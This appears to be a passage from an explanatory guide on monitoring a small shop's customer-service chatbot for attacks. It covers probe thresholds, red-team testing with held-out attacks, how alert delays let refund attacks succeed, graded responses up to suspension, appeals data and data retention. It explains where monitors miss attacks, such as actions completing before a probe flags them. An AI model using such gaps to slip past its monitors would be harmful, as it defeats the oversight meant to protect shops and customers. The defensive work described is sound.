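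Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional attack detected. When Kramár and colleagues set their probe's threshold, they gave the false-alarm rate on everyday requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. If 0.1% of requests were malicious, that weighting would make one missed attack about as bad as 100 false alarms. Preventing an attack that obtains a £12 refund might not justify turning away 100 customers, but preventing a leak of the customer database would.

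A mediocre classifier may be good enough for a small shop. With 10,000 messages a month and the same error rates, the bookshop would get about 109 alerts, nine or ten of them real. One person could read them all in under four hours.

### Testing the monitor

Reading the alerts reveals false alarms but not missed attacks. In the million-request example, the original classifier misses 50 attacks among 989,060 unflagged requests. Someone who read a random 1,000 of those requests would have about a 5% chance of finding an attack. The shop therefore has to send its own attacks and count how many the monitor catches.

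The tester can replay traces from earlier tests in the test copy to see which attacks raise an alert and how long each alert takes. Suppose an attacker sends one email a minute and each has a 15% chance of getting a refund. After 40 minutes the attacker would have about six refunds, but an alert after five minutes would probably limit the loss to at most one. The test should also measure how long staff take to act on the alert, since they may not see one sent at 2 a.m. until the shop opens.

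Published detection rates may not take this delay into account. In a replay of attacks on Reflection AI's model, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Alfano and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the reply. That makes sense for text that the service can hold back until then, but an action such as a refund might already have gone through before the probe flags the attack.

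The shop should keep some attacks out of the monitor's development. If it writes a rule to catch 20 emails and then tests the rule on the same 20, a perfect score is little evidence that the rule will catch other attacks. Kramár and colleagues used different prompts to train the probe, set its threshold and measure its accuracy, and took many of them from different sources. The shop can ask a second tester to write new attacks and keep them from whoever maintains the monitor. It should also hold back some adaptive tests.

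The shop needs a lot of harmless traffic to measure false alarms. Even if a classifier flags none of 6,000 harmless messages, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.05%. Shadow deployment is a practical way to collect enough traffic, because the classifier scores every live message without blocking any customers. Staff then check the flagged messages to see how many were real attacks.

The monitor must treat authorised tests like any other traffic. If it skips messages from the tester's account, the test can't show whether the monitor detects attacks. It is better for the monitor to raise its usual alert and for the alert system to check the account against a private list of testers, so that staff can record the result without suspending anyone. The list should specify accounts and dates, because an attacker can also claim in an email to be running an "authorised security test".

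Reporting a flaw doesn't prove that someone is a researcher. Anthropic describes an attacker who broke into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. How someone used their access, such as to copy the customer list, is better evidence of whether they are a researcher.

### From an alert to a suspension

If the service in the million-request example suspended every account that triggered an alert, it would wrongly suspend about ten customers for each attacker. Its response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do. The bookshop might use the following steps.

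| Evidence | Response | Effect on an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|
| One weak alert | Log it | None |
| Several alerts in one conversation | Have staff approve any refund | A delay |
| An attempt to refund someone else's order | Reject it, pause the chat and have a person review it | No chat until the review, but email and phone still work |
| Repeated attempts, confirmed by a person | Suspend the account and tell the provider | No account until an appeal succeeds |

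Providers take similar steps. OpenAI may watch an account more closely, restrict what it can do, or suspend or ban it. Accounts that seem riskier get a version of Astra that refuses more requests, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI warns that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic can ask users to verify their identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale.

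Suspending an account is also less likely to keep out a determined attacker than an ordinary customer. The people behind the platform for virus researchers regained access within days of Anthropic's bans. An honest customer who loses an account is less likely to open another under a false name.

People who lose an account by mistake need a way to appeal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Reversals equaled 10.6% of appeals, up from about 3% in the previous six months, when Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The increase could mean that the company made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or heard from more people with a good case.

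None of these figures is an error rate for bans. The reversals equal only 0.4% of the bans in the same period, but most banned users never appealed. Some presumably had no grounds to appeal because they had created fake accounts, while others may not have known how to appeal or may have thought it wasn't worth the trouble.

At the bookshop, a suspended customer should be able to appeal by email or phone, because they can no longer use the chatbot. Someone other than the person who suspended the account should review the appeal, and should see the full conversation and the rule that raised the alert. The shop can use successful appeals to correct its rules.

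### How long to keep conversations

A reviewer can only check conversations that the shop has kept, but any stored conversation could leak. If the chatbot reveals a customer's address to a stranger, the log holds another copy of the address. Governments may also request records, and Anthropic notes that some requests cover the content of conversations.

Some business customers choose zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their conversations. This protects trade secrets and personal data but makes misuse harder to investigate. The platform for virus researchers used a zero-retention service, which hid the content of its requests. Anthropic concludes that providers need to retain some data to offer advanced biology capabilities safely. A hospital or law firm could reasonably reply that it shouldn't have to expose confidential records because other customers misbehave.

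Monitoring can work without long-term storage. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra's conversations in real time even for customers with zero data retention. But when the monitor stops one of these conversations, OpenAI can't always explain the decision in detail, which makes it harder to challenge.

If the bookshop is British, data protection law requires it to keep personal data no longer than necessary. It could delete ordinary conversations after 30 days and keep only a count of each account's alerts and refund attempts for a year. Staff could then still spot an account that makes one suspicious request a month, but they could not read its older messages. The shop could keep the full record of a confirmed attack until the case and any appeal are over. It should also tell customers what it keeps and limit who can read the log.

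The bookshop also needs to know who else receives its customers' messages. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model. Some requests included internal code and working login details. This is a competitor's account, but the bookshop can guard against the risk by listing in its contract every company that may process or store the conversations.
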